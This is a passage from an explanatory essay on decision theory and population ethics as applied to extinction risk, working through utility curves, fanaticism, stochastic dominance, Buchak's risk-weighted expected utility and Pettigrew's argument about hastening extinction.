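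| Enhancement of 1 per cent | +505 | Not affected by this question |

Advancing progress by one year skips a year at today's low level. In exchange, we get an extra year at the highest level if the end date stays fixed, but nothing if humanity's end also comes a year sooner. That could happen if, for example, progress leads to a technology that destroys us. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that we know too little about how progress affects the end date to be confident that faster progress is good. He suggests either studying this link or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, to change where humanity is going and not just when it gets there.

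Replacing the stagnant future with the expanding one permanently changes the height of the curve, so in the running example it gains far more than starting the same expansion earlier would. Ord's framework also covers changes unrelated to size. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* notes that if humanity's values become fixed at some stage, improving them beforehand could mean millions of years under better values.

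### When more lives add less

All these calculations assume that lives around a distant star are worth as much as the same lives on Earth. One reason to doubt this is that many of them might be nearly identical. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible. If the diversity of lives matters, such a future could miss out on almost all the value available.

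Repetition makes little difference to the gamble unless it is almost total. Suppose that exact copies add no value, and that all the lives in the stagnant future are distinct. If only 10¹⁶ of the 10²⁴ lives in the expanding future are distinct, their total value falls from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶, but p\* is still 99.5 per cent. It falls to 50 per cent only if the expanding future has no more distinct lives than the stagnant one, and its only advantage is that each life is twice as good.

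The case for diminishing value is stronger for achievements. Mogensen describes Hurka's "single-peak" principle, which holds that the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is worth the most and that the value of repetitions falls towards zero. Unless the supply of possible achievements is very large, a long-lived humanity will eventually run short of new ones. An expanding civilisation has more people to make discoveries, but humanity might make most of the same discoveries in a million years on Earth.

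Hurka's case for averaging excellence, which earlier counted against a mediocre stagnant future, can also count against expansion. A thousand new worlds that repeated Earth's achievements less well would lower the average. Parfit's remark that the highest achievements matter most instead suggests ranking futures only by their best achievement. Extra worlds would then matter only because they provide more chances to surpass everything that came before.

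Neither rule transfers easily to welfare. The thousandth proof of a theorem adds little to mathematics, but a good meal is as enjoyable for the thousandth person as for the first. Anyone who discounts repeated happiness must also decide whether to discount repeated agony, and that discount is much harder to accept. Mogensen points out a further problem for Hurka's approach in the very long run. It defines excellence as the full development of human nature, which our descendants may not have.

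### When expansion spreads suffering

Expansion would multiply suffering as well as happiness. Baum and colleagues observe that if suffering counts for more than happiness, the growth of humanity could be bad. They add that even total welfare today may be negative once we include farm animals, since people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion of them in 2012. Cultured meat might end that practice without expansion into space.

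*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) collects arguments for and against expecting a good future. The hopeful arguments are that violence, disease and poverty have declined, that people generally seem to want good things more than bad ones, and that cooperation benefits those who take part. But much of this progress has benefited beings who could demand it or offer something in return, and factory farming grew during the same period. Anthis thinks the most numerous minds in the long run could be small, strange digital ones with no political power, and that the beings who can suffer may not be able to protect themselves. A civilisation might also deliberately create suffering to threaten its rivals.

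Anthis scored the weight of each argument and combined the scores in several ways, including other people's estimates. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often different methods gave each result, not the chances of good and bad futures. The scores are subjective and many of the arguments overlap, as Anthis acknowledges. They are weak evidence that expansion would be bad, but they are a reason to question the usual assumption that it would be very good.

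That assumption matters a great deal in the running example. Suppose that expansion leads either to the good future or to its mirror image, worth −2 × 10²⁴. If the chance of the mirror image is 49.9 per cent, the expected value of expansion is 4 × 10²¹ and p\* is still very close to 1, at 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the chance is 50.1 per cent, the expected value is −4 × 10²¹, and we should refuse the risky course whatever the chance of extinction, because extinction and expansion are both worse in expectation than stagnation. If the bad future is a hundred times as bad as the good one is good, the expected value of expansion turns negative once the chance of the bad future exceeds about 1 per cent.

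Anthis gives two replies to the argument that we should keep our options open by surviving first and deciding about expansion later. First, the argument assumes that our descendants will choose well, which pessimists doubt. Second, nobody may be able to call off an expansion once self-copying probes have left the solar system. The second reply supports improving our values before we leave more than it counts against survival.

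### Surviving and flourishing

A future can also fall short without being bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives this century multiplied by how well things go if it does. They set extinction at 0 and a "best feasible" future at 1, where best feasible means better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things could go. A "mostly-great" future scores at least 0.5.

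If the chance of survival is 94 per cent and the average surviving future scores 0.1, the expected value is 0.094. Removing all extinction risk would add only 0.006. Raising the average score to 0.2 would add 0.094, more than 15 times as much.

The case for a low average score starts with how easily one mistake can spoil an otherwise excellent world. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who live at peace and cause little animal suffering. That world could still be far too small, and its people could mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life good or divide the resources of space unjustly, perhaps without ever noticing any of these flaws.

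Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48.

How rare mostly-great futures are depends on how value grows with resources. If it grows linearly, a mostly-great future requires humanity to use nearly all the resources within reach. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Value also depends on how the resources are used, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses to produce far more value than the rest. In one survey they cite, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience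 as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about minds in the far future, but it does suggest that good experiences vary widely.

A ceiling on value makes success easier only if it is low and applies to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast populations elsewhere, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over so small a range value rises almost in proportion to what humanity adds.

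Even then, a lot depends on how the good and the bad combine. Suppose we limit each separately, and a common-sense utopia reaches half the upper limit. A civilisation that fills the universe then loses half of the achievable value if it contains one solar system's worth of equally intense misery. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, high scores become easy to reach. But this implausibly implies that a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of equal happiness and one common-sense utopia would together make a mostly-great future.

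Several replies accept much of this. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay, argues that people may still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because people deliberately build them. If our descendants identify the best futures and work towards them, or if groups with different values reach good compromises, the average score could be high.

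A forum reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, criticises the multiplication model for leaving out futures worse than extinction, since its factors are never negative. It also argues that MacAskill understates what follows from his own reasoning. With hundreds of factors, the average future might achieve only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of the best, which would make work on flourishing astronomically more important than work on survival. That result depends on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too, which would raise the average product.

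A practical objection is that nobody knows how to raise the score. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill himself considers this the strongest argument against giving priority to flourishing. In the example above, removing a tenth of the extinction risk adds 0.0006, and so does raising the average score from 0.1 to about 0.1006. The second improvement is tiny, but we have little idea what resources it would require or whether it would last.

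Moorhouse and MacAskill also apply their scale to a choice much like the one in the running example. The safer option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future. The bolder option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence equally between a linear view, on which common-sense utopia scores almost nothing, and two views with ceilings, on which it scores 0.8. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on all three views, the safer option wins easily, mainly because on one view dystopia is 10,000 times as bad as the best future is good. If the views are instead matched in pairs, at points where their valuations seem to coincide, the linear view has more influence and the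 bolder option wins.

The scores come from gambles, like Bangkok's score in the holiday lottery. Someone might think common-sense utopia contains only half as much value as the best future and still give it 0.8, because she is reluctant to risk extinction for a chance at the best future. Some of the disagreement over how many futures count as mostly great may therefore be about risk rather than how good those futures would be.

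## From expected lives to expected utility

The running example began by assuming that utility equals total welfare. On that assumption, a future with ten billion times as many lives justifies almost any risk of extinction. Decision theory permits this assumption but does not require it, and other permitted assumptions give very different answers.

### What the theorems establish

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about expected utility. It concerns someone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

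- She can compare any two gambles.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise to one that yields B with that probability and C otherwise. This condition is called independence.

The theorem lets us then give every outcome a number, her utility for it, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. As with the three holidays, these numbers only record her preferences. Someone who would accept a 99 per cent chance of extinction for the sake of the expanding future can meet all four conditions, and so can someone who would refuse a 1 per cent chance.

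In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an everyday version of the same choice. You would like to go for a walk, but deer may eat your garden while you are out. If saving the garden is worth ten walks to you, staying at home lies nine-tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best. You should go out only if the chance of deer is below 10 per cent, your break-even probability. You can calculate that figure from the theory once you have decided what the garden is worth. You can also infer the garden's worth from your choice. If you stay at home because of a 1 per cent chance of deer, you are treating the garden as worth more than a hundred walks. Similarly, someone who refuses the risky course at a 1 per cent chance of extinction must place the stagnant future at least 99 per cent of the way from the empty future to the expanding one.

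The theorem doesn't imply that we should maximise expected value. Tarsney (2018) notes in *Exceeding Expectations* that the usual argument for doing so appeals to the long run. As the number of independent gambles grows, someone who always maximises expected value becomes almost certain to do better than someone who follows any other given rule. That is a good reason for an insurance company to treat losses in proportion to their size, but it has little force for extinction, because a single extinction ends the series of gambles.

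### Curves in the running example

Let utility depend only on N, the total number of lives including the ten billion people now alive, which is about 10¹⁰, 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ in the empty, stagnant and expanding futures. If utility is the logarithm of N to base 10, every tenfold increase in lives adds one unit, and

p\* = (24 − 14) / (24 − 10) ≈ 0.71.

The break-even probability, p\*, falls from almost 1 to about 71 per cent. A logarithm grows slowly but has no upper bound, so a larger prize can still justify a larger risk. If the expanding future held 10⁴⁵ digital lives, the largest figure in Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, p\* would be 89 per cent.

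A bounded utility function has a maximum that utility cannot exceed, however many lives there are. One example is N/(N + K), where N is the number of lives and K is a positive constant. It rises towards 1 as N grows and equals 1/2 when N equals K.

| K | Utility if empty | Utility if stagnant | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.02 per cent |
| 10¹² | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 per cent |
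| 10¹⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 50 per cent |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 99 per cent |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 − 10⁻⁶ |

The expanding future has a utility of almost exactly 1 in every row. K is the only input that changes between rows, yet the result ranges from extreme caution to near-total disregard for extinction. Anyone who uses such a curve therefore needs a reason for their choice of K.

K is the number of lives that would be exactly as good as an even chance of either no lives or an unlimited number. But few people could say whether their own K is a trillion, which makes p\* 1 per cent, or a hundred trillion, which makes it 50 per cent. Studying how people make ordinary choices about saving lives would not help. The curve is almost straight for populations far smaller than K, so someone with K at 10¹² and someone with K at 10¹⁶ would make practically the same decisions about hospitals and road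 safety.

We could instead start from a verdict we trust. If 10 per cent seems the highest acceptable chance of extinction in the running example, K must be about 1.1 × 10¹³. Although this looks circular, we can check its consequences, because the same K applies to every other gamble. We would accept at most a 5 per cent risk of extinction to double the number of lives in the stagnant future, and at most 10 per cent for a future of any size. Someone who finds these limits reasonable has some support for the curve, though only from further intuitions about enormous numbers. We also can't infer how quickly utility should level off from the number of people who have lived or the number who could live in future.

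Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that a ceiling on utility can express either of two beliefs. The first is that additional lives eventually add almost no value, as on the variable-value rules. The second is that every life adds the same value, but we should be averse to risking value already within reach. Someone who accepts the total view can consistently hold the second belief and refuse to gamble for the expanding future.

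### Goetz's card game

Phil Goetz, a writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed a card game in 2009 that makes maximising expected utility look suicidal. Half the cards in an endless deck have a star, and drawing one doubles your utility for the rest of your life. A tenth have a skull, which kills you. The others do nothing. You can draw as many cards as you like.

If death has a utility of zero, each draw multiplies your expected utility by

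0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4.

After ten draws, your expected utility is about 29 times its starting value, and you have a 35 per cent chance of being alive. After a hundred draws, it is 4 × 10¹⁴ times its starting value, and your chance of being alive is about one in 38,000. One more draw always looks worthwhile, so you never stop, and you are certain to die eventually.

The game seems absurd partly because we take "double your utility" to mean "make your life twice as pleasant" or "twice as long". In decision theory, a life has twice the utility of yours, with death at zero, only if you would accept an even chance of death to get it. Anyone who would accept that has little reason to fear a card with a one in ten chance of being a skull. If no life could be good enough for you to take that risk, then the prize is impossible in your case.

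Suppose that a star doubles the years you have left, and that your utility for T more years is T/(T + 50). With 50 years left, your utility is 0.5 and a draw raises its expected value to 0.53, so you should play. With 100 years left, a draw leaves your expected utility unchanged. With 200 years left, a draw lowers your expected utility from 0.8 to 0.76, so you should stop. The case for drawing forever requires a prize whose utility can keep doubling, which a bounded utility function rules out.

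### From gambles to people

Goetz (2009), in *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, also argued that the theorem has consequences for population ethics. He started from the fact that expected utility is an average over possible outcomes. A person who maximises it doesn't care how evenly utility is spread over her possible futures. For example, an even chance of 10 or 0 is as good to her as 5 for certain. Goetz thought that combining the utilities of different people was the same kind of ethical decision as combining possible futures. If the four conditions are right for gambles, he argued, they are probably right for populations too, and we should maximise the average utility of the people in them. He concluded that we must either accept the average view or stop treating rational choice as maximising expected utility.

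The argument depends partly on an ambiguity between welfare and utility. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her welfare. An even chance of welfare 100 or 0 then has an expected utility of 5, the same as welfare 25 for certain. She is indifferent to how utility is spread across possible outcomes because her utility already reflects her aversion to spread in welfare. Her indifference does not establish whether society should be indifferent to how welfare is spread across different people. Goetz recognised that utility already includes this kind of adjustment, and said he was claiming only an analogy between the two ways of averaging.

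The analogy works only if the independence condition holds for people, and a reply by Wei Dai shows how much that assumes. Someone who wants the gap between the best-off and the worst-off to be as small as possible prefers a pair of people with welfare levels of 9 and 11 to a pair at 4 and 7. If a third person at 5 is added to each pair, the gaps become 6 and 3, and her preference reverses. Independence rules out such reversals, so applying it to populations excludes concern for equality from the start, which is a large part of what Goetz wanted to prove. Independence is more plausible for gambles because only one of the possible outcomes will happen, whereas the people in a population all exist.

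The argument also doesn't settle the choice between the average and total views. Probabilities always add up to 1, so nothing in a gamble corresponds to having more people. The theorem therefore gives no way to compare populations of different sizes, and neither does Harsanyi's.

In an example from Goetz, Betty and Veronica live in a nursing home, and neither remembers who got a balloon the day before. Both like balloons, but Veronica likes them slightly more. Giving Veronica the balloon every day would maximise total happiness. Many of us would still prefer to give Betty at least some chance of it, even though she would never notice the unfairness.

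### Equal risks and large accidents

Risk analysts have often wanted public policy to spread the risk of death evenly and also to avoid accidents that kill many people at once. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that these aims can conflict if we judge outcomes only by the number of deaths and maximise expected utility.

Two people are enough to show why. In one plan, a particular person dies for certain and the other is safe. In another, each faces an independent 50 per cent chance of death, so there is a one in four chance that nobody dies, a one in two chance that one person dies and a one in four chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 1 in both plans. Writing u(n) for the utility of n deaths, we prefer the equal plan only if

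¼ u(0) + ½ u(1) + ¼ u(2) > u(1),

which means that u(0) + u(2) is more than twice u(1). The second death must then be less bad than the first. But someone who wants to avoid large accidents would rather have one certain death than an even chance of two deaths or none, and for her twice u(1) must be more than u(0) + u(2). No utility function satisfies both inequalities.

One response is to toss a coin to decide which of the two people dies. Each then has the same chance of survival, and no more than one dies. This avoids the conflict by linking the two risks, which is not possible for many hazards. A second response is to value fairness in its own right, so that two outcomes with the same number of deaths can differ in value.

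Logarithmic and bounded curves both make each extra death worse than the last, so they build in an aversion to large accidents. Anyone who adopts one must prefer one person's certain death to two people each facing an independent 50 per cent chance of death, unless she also counts fairness. Carlsmith gives an argument against this aversion. Suppose that one ball will be drawn at random from an urn of 100, and that drawing ball 1 will save 1,000 people, including Bob. Saving Bob on ball 2 instead is neither better nor worse for him, since the two balls are equally likely. If we keep moving people in this way until each ball saves ten, we save ten people for certain. A 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people should then be as good as saving ten for certain, which is what a straight-line relationship between value and lives saved implies.

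The argument assumes that only each person's chance of survival matters, which someone averse to large accidents denies. The assumption has strong appeal when applied to a group of people who are all in danger.

Carlsmith adds that if 1,000 people are drowning, saving one at random gives each a 0.1 per cent chance of survival and the gamble gives each 1 per cent, so all of them would want us to gamble. That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to the running example, where our choice determines whether the people at stake will ever exist.

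We can think extinction worse than many separate deaths without having a special aversion to large accidents. If ten billion people each face an independent 1 per cent risk of death, about 100 million will die. If they share a single 1 per cent risk, the expected number of deaths is the same, but there is also a 1 per cent chance of losing the 10¹⁴ lives of the stagnant future. That adds an expected loss of 10¹² lives, ten thousand times the expected deaths, so the shared risk is far worse even if utility is linear in the number of lives.

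### Reckless, timid or intransitive

The strongest reason to want a ceiling on utility comes from gambles whose prizes have no upper limit. The St Petersburg gamble gives a one in two chance of 2 units of utility, a one in four chance of 4, a one in eight chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The gamble is then better than every prize it could offer. If you had seen the result of your ticket, you would swap it for a new one however much you had won, even though the two tickets were equally good before the draw. If utility has a ceiling, expected utility can't exceed it, and this problem doesn't arise.

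Beckstead and Thomas show that giving up the ceiling has unappealing consequences, even for people who reject expected utility theory, and that keeping it does too. In their opening story, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, your chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹.

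There are three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better than any sure thing. On a timid theory, there is some point at which no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. The third option is to give up transitivity and say that each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first.

Ten of these trades can also take us from the stagnant future to the expanding one, turning 10¹⁴ lives into 10²⁴, with a combined extinction risk of just under 1 per cent. Anyone who would refuse the risky course at that level of risk must either refuse one of the ten trades or reject transitivity. With K at 10¹², we should accept the first trade and refuse the second. With K at 10¹⁴, we should stop after the third. With logarithmic utility, we should accept about a thousand trades, which would bring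 the chance of extinction to 63 per cent.

Refusing to trade a slightly lower chance of success for a much larger prize is harder to defend than it may seem. Beckstead and Thomas consider a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we could change it so that a winning ticket saves ten times as many, but with a 1 per cent chance that the mechanism fails and saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. Each further round multiplies the main prize by ten and reduces the number saved after a failure by one, while the chance of failure stays the same. After 1,000 rounds, a failure saves nobody, so we have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number. If every round was an improvement, we should prefer this to the original raffle, but a theory that is timid at this point implies that we shouldn't.

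Bounded utility functions also permit extreme caution at moderate odds. If 10¹⁰ happy years bring you very close to the upper bound, you should refuse a change to a coin toss that raises the prize for heads from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ happy years but adds one second of misery on tails.

Another way to avoid recklessness is to ignore very small probabilities. The simplest version fails because we can divide any outcome into cases so specific that each is too unlikely to count. Beckstead and Thomas repair it by ignoring the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. This still has strange results near the probability threshold, where a chance of saving one life can be better than a slightly smaller chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives. And in the running example, if we ignore chances below one in 100,000 and otherwise count lives, the risky course is still better at a 99.998 per cent chance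 of extinction. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes doesn't remove recklessness either, unless utility has a ceiling or the weighting reduces some small probabilities to practically nothing.

Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. His main case is a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. One is certain to prevent a death from malaria. The other funds research that might, in the distant future, allow infinitely many blissful lives to run on an exotic form of matter. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better option even though its chance of success could be one in 10¹⁰⁰. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but notes that people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with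 a rate of one in a million.

Wilkinson argues that multiplying every prize by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. Bounded functions violate this. Suppose lives are measured from a baseline of none and K is 10¹². A 90 per cent chance of 2 × 10¹⁰ lives is then better than 10¹⁰ for certain, but a 90 per cent chance of 2 × 10¹⁴ is worse than 10¹⁴ for certain. Wilkinson says that an extra dollar or apple can sensibly matter less when you have many, but an extra unit of moral value can't. Someone who defends a bounded function can reply that she agrees about what each unit is worth and disagrees only about risking units she could have for certain. The argument is therefore stronger against those who think additional lives matter less than against those who are averse to risk.

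Recklessness faces a serious problem when infinite prizes are possible. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any certain finite good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be too. A reckless person would then give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one, unless she had proof that the infinite prize was impossible. Wilkinson accepts this result.

In the blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to Beckstead and Thomas by questioning formal decision theory itself. He regards it as a tool that fails when values are huge, and thinks we can sometimes depart from it without being irrational. People managed without it for most of history. This is a reasonable response to the devil's offers, but decisions about extinction risk are among the few real ones in which the values may be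 huge, and without the theory we still need some way to decide how much risk is too much.

### When distant lives change the verdict

A curve over total lives has to include lives that our choice can't affect. Suppose there are Z of them, in the past or in other galaxies. For the bounded function used here, adding Z to the population in every future has the same effect on p\* as raising K by Z.

| Unaffected lives | p\* with log N | p\* with N/(N + 10¹²) |
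|---|---|---|
| None | 71 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10¹¹ | 77 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| 10¹⁴ | 97 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10²⁰ | 1 − 10⁻⁷ | 1 − 10⁻⁶ |

The second row counts the people who have already died. The last row is a conservative figure for all the vertebrates that have ever lived. With so many background lives, a function that seemed to forbid more than a 1 per cent chance of extinction permits near-certain extinction, for the same reason that the average view did.

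Utility curves of the form 1 − e^(−N/K) avoid this result, because unaffected lives shrink all the gaps in utility between futures by the same factor and leave p\* unchanged. But these curves level off so sharply that p\* falls from 37 per cent when K is 10¹⁴ to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when K is 10¹². They also do not avoid a more general problem, described by Beckstead and Thomas, that arises when it is uncertain whether distant lives exist.

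Suppose that another galaxy will contain a number of good lives only if some random event happens there. We can create the same number of good lives here if a different event happens, or a trillion times as many if the first event happens, which is over a trillion times as likely. The second option seems obviously better, since it creates more lives with a greater probability. Yet in some such cases a timid theory denies this, because the larger group would exist only if the distant lives did too.

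Another of their examples concerns a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations faked the records of a happy past. If the records are true, the world is already near the ceiling and further benefits add almost nothing. The inhabitants might therefore choose a policy that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true over one that helps everyone if it is false.

Wilkinson makes the same point using ancient Egypt. If adding a constant amount of value to every outcome can change which gamble is better, we may need to study Egyptian history before deciding what to do about the future. The average view faces the same objection. A supporter of bounded utility could count only the lives that her choice affects, but in the earlier example, two people who followed such a rule ended up with an outcome neither wanted.

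Tarsney thinks that uncertainty about distant lives can justify some of the conclusions of expected value reasoning without its extreme ones. He relies on a weak principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. In the running example, neither option dominates, because the safe one is certain to produce 10¹⁴ lives and only the risky one could produce 10²⁴.

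Suppose we are very unsure how much value the rest of the universe contains. We can then compare options by the chance each gives that the universe as a whole reaches each level of value. A sure gain of 10¹⁴ lives barely changes that chance if our uncertainty covers a far wider range. A 1 per cent chance of 10²⁴ lives can raise it by more at every level, provided that extreme totals remain fairly likely. Wilkinson gives a sufficient condition for Cauchy distributions, which have such heavy tails. The condition is that the distribution's scale, half the width of the range containing the middle half of the probability, is at least the sure gain divided by the chance of success. Here that is 10¹⁴/0.01, or 10¹⁶ lives. If the condition holds, the risky course dominates despite a 99 per cent chance of extinction.

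Every utility function that rises with total value respects stochastic dominance, so this conclusion applies even to someone whose function has a low ceiling. The smaller the chance of success, the wider the uncertainty has to be for the risky option to dominate. At one in a billion, the required scale is 10²³ lives. For small enough chances the risky option no longer dominates, and Tarsney says we may refuse it even if its expected value is higher. He wanted to explain why passing up a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit seems optional rather than irrational. According to a Global Priorities Institute summary of his later work, he thinks sceptics about fanaticism should adopt this kind of permissive view and not insist that such gambles are wrong.

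Wilkinson objects that this approach can lead us to act against our own foreseeable judgement. Suppose someone who rejects fanaticism is uncertain how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilisation contained, and years of research could reveal the exact amount. She might know that, whatever the research found, she would no longer consider the risky option better. But until she does the research, stochastic dominance requires her to choose it.

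Tarsney's result also assumes that the value elsewhere in the universe is independent of both our choice and its outcome, which is doubtful for extinction. If technological civilisations usually destroy themselves, we should expect fewer lives elsewhere and a lower chance of our own success. The value elsewhere would then tend to be higher in cases where we succeed, so uncertainty about it might not make the risky course dominant.

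## Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

In expected utility theory, a person's caution about risk can come only from the utilities she assigns to outcomes. If her utility rises in proportion to the number of lives saved, she must prefer an even chance of saving 2,001 people to saving 1,000 for certain. Under risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in 2013, a person can refuse that gamble without valuing any life less.

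### Building up from the worst outcome

Buchak (2019) explains the theory in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* with the example of a job at a start-up. The company has a 20 per cent chance of failure (with a utility of 1 for you), a 50 per cent chance of moderate success (utility 4), a 29 per cent chance of great success (6) and a 1 per cent chance of amazing success (7).

We can work out the expected utility from the bottom up. You get at least 1 whatever happens. You have an 80 per cent chance of gaining at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of gaining a further 2, and a 1 per cent chance of gaining the last 1:

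1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Buchak's theory replaces each of these chances, x, with r(x). The risk function r rises from 0 when x is 0 to 1 when x is 1. If r(x) = x², the job is worth

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10.

You would then turn the job down for a dull one with a certain utility of 3.5, even though the job you turned down has the higher expected utility. Squaring hardly changes a probability close to 1 but almost eliminates a small one, so improvements that you would get in only a few cases lose most of their weight. Taking the square root instead has the opposite effect and makes the job worth 4.88.

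Buchak thinks reason alone doesn't determine how to balance making bad outcomes less bad against keeping a chance of very good ones. Differences in attitude to risk matter most when a gamble happens only once, as with extinction, and its worst outcomes are far worse than the rest.

A puzzle published by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953 provides some evidence that people think this way. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) gives a version with 100 lottery tickets. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory cannot produce both preferences, whatever utilities people assign to money, because the two choices differ only in the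 prize on 89 of the tickets, which is $1 million under both options in the first choice and nothing under both options in the second.

If r(x) = x² and $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, the preferred option has the higher value in both choices, 1 against 0.99 in the first and 0.020 against 0.012 in the second. Some decision theorists would explain these preferences by regret instead, since winning nothing feels worse if you gave up a certain $1 million.

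### The running example

On the risky course, the worst outcome is the empty future, and the only possible improvement is to the expanding one, with a chance of 1 − p. The break-even probability p\* therefore satisfies

r(1 − p\*) = (U(stagnant) − U(empty)) / (U(expanding) − U(empty)).

The right-hand side is the lowest chance of success that expected utility theory accepts. If r(x) = x², the lowest acceptable chance becomes the square root of that value. If we count lives, it rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵, so p\* falls from 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 − 10⁻⁵. If we instead use the bounded utility N/(N + K) with K = 10¹⁴, it rises from 50 to 71 per cent, so p\* falls from 50 to 29 per cent.

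Extra weight on the worst outcome therefore matters when the utilities are fairly close together, but has little effect when the prize is ten billion times as large as the safe option. To bring p\* down to 10 per cent while counting lives, r would have to be about x²¹⁸. Someone with that risk function would consider a 99 per cent chance of saving a life only 11 per cent as valuable as saving it for certain.

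### Choosing for future people

So far the risk function has described the attitude to risk of the person making the choice. Buchak argues that when a choice affects someone else, we should use that person's attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude a reasonable person could have. In her example, a driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but he doesn't need it to stop and fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to take the risk.

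We can't know future people's attitudes to risk, and there will be many of them. Buchak concludes that when a decision mainly affects a large group of future people, we should make a very risk-avoidant choice. She suggests that a reasonable person could care about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but not much more. This makes r(½) equal to one sixth. If r(x) has the form xᵏ, then k is about 2.58.

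Her example concerns climate policy. Without limits on emissions, future people face a 5 per cent chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000 to them, and otherwise get 500. With strict limits, the chance of the same disaster falls to 1 per cent, but they otherwise get 0. Expected utility is higher without limits (−25) than with strict limits (−100). With an exponent of 2.5, strict limits (−248) are much better than no limits (−764).

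In the running example, even the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable lowers p\* only to about 99.99 per cent if we count lives. The principle requires more caution than expected utility theory, but by itself it doesn't rule out accepting a near-certain risk of extinction for a large enough prize.

Buchak admits that she can't explain why people may complain that we took too much risk on their behalf but not that we took too little. She relies on cases like the seatbelts, where most of us seem to judge this way.

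### Pettigrew's four futures

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that the same theory can support extinction. He considers someone who can give money to a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the risk of extinction, or to a Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity. His example has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

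| Future | Probability without a donation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Middling | About 99 per cent | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 per cent | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

The two long futures each contain ten billion people at a time for a billion years. The middling future covers everything from a long, mediocre existence to a short, happy one.

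Either donation changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Donating to the Happy Future Fund therefore raises expected value by about a billion units, and donating to the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by about as much. But Pettigrew finds that for any exponent above 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation is the best option and the Happy Future Fund is the worst.

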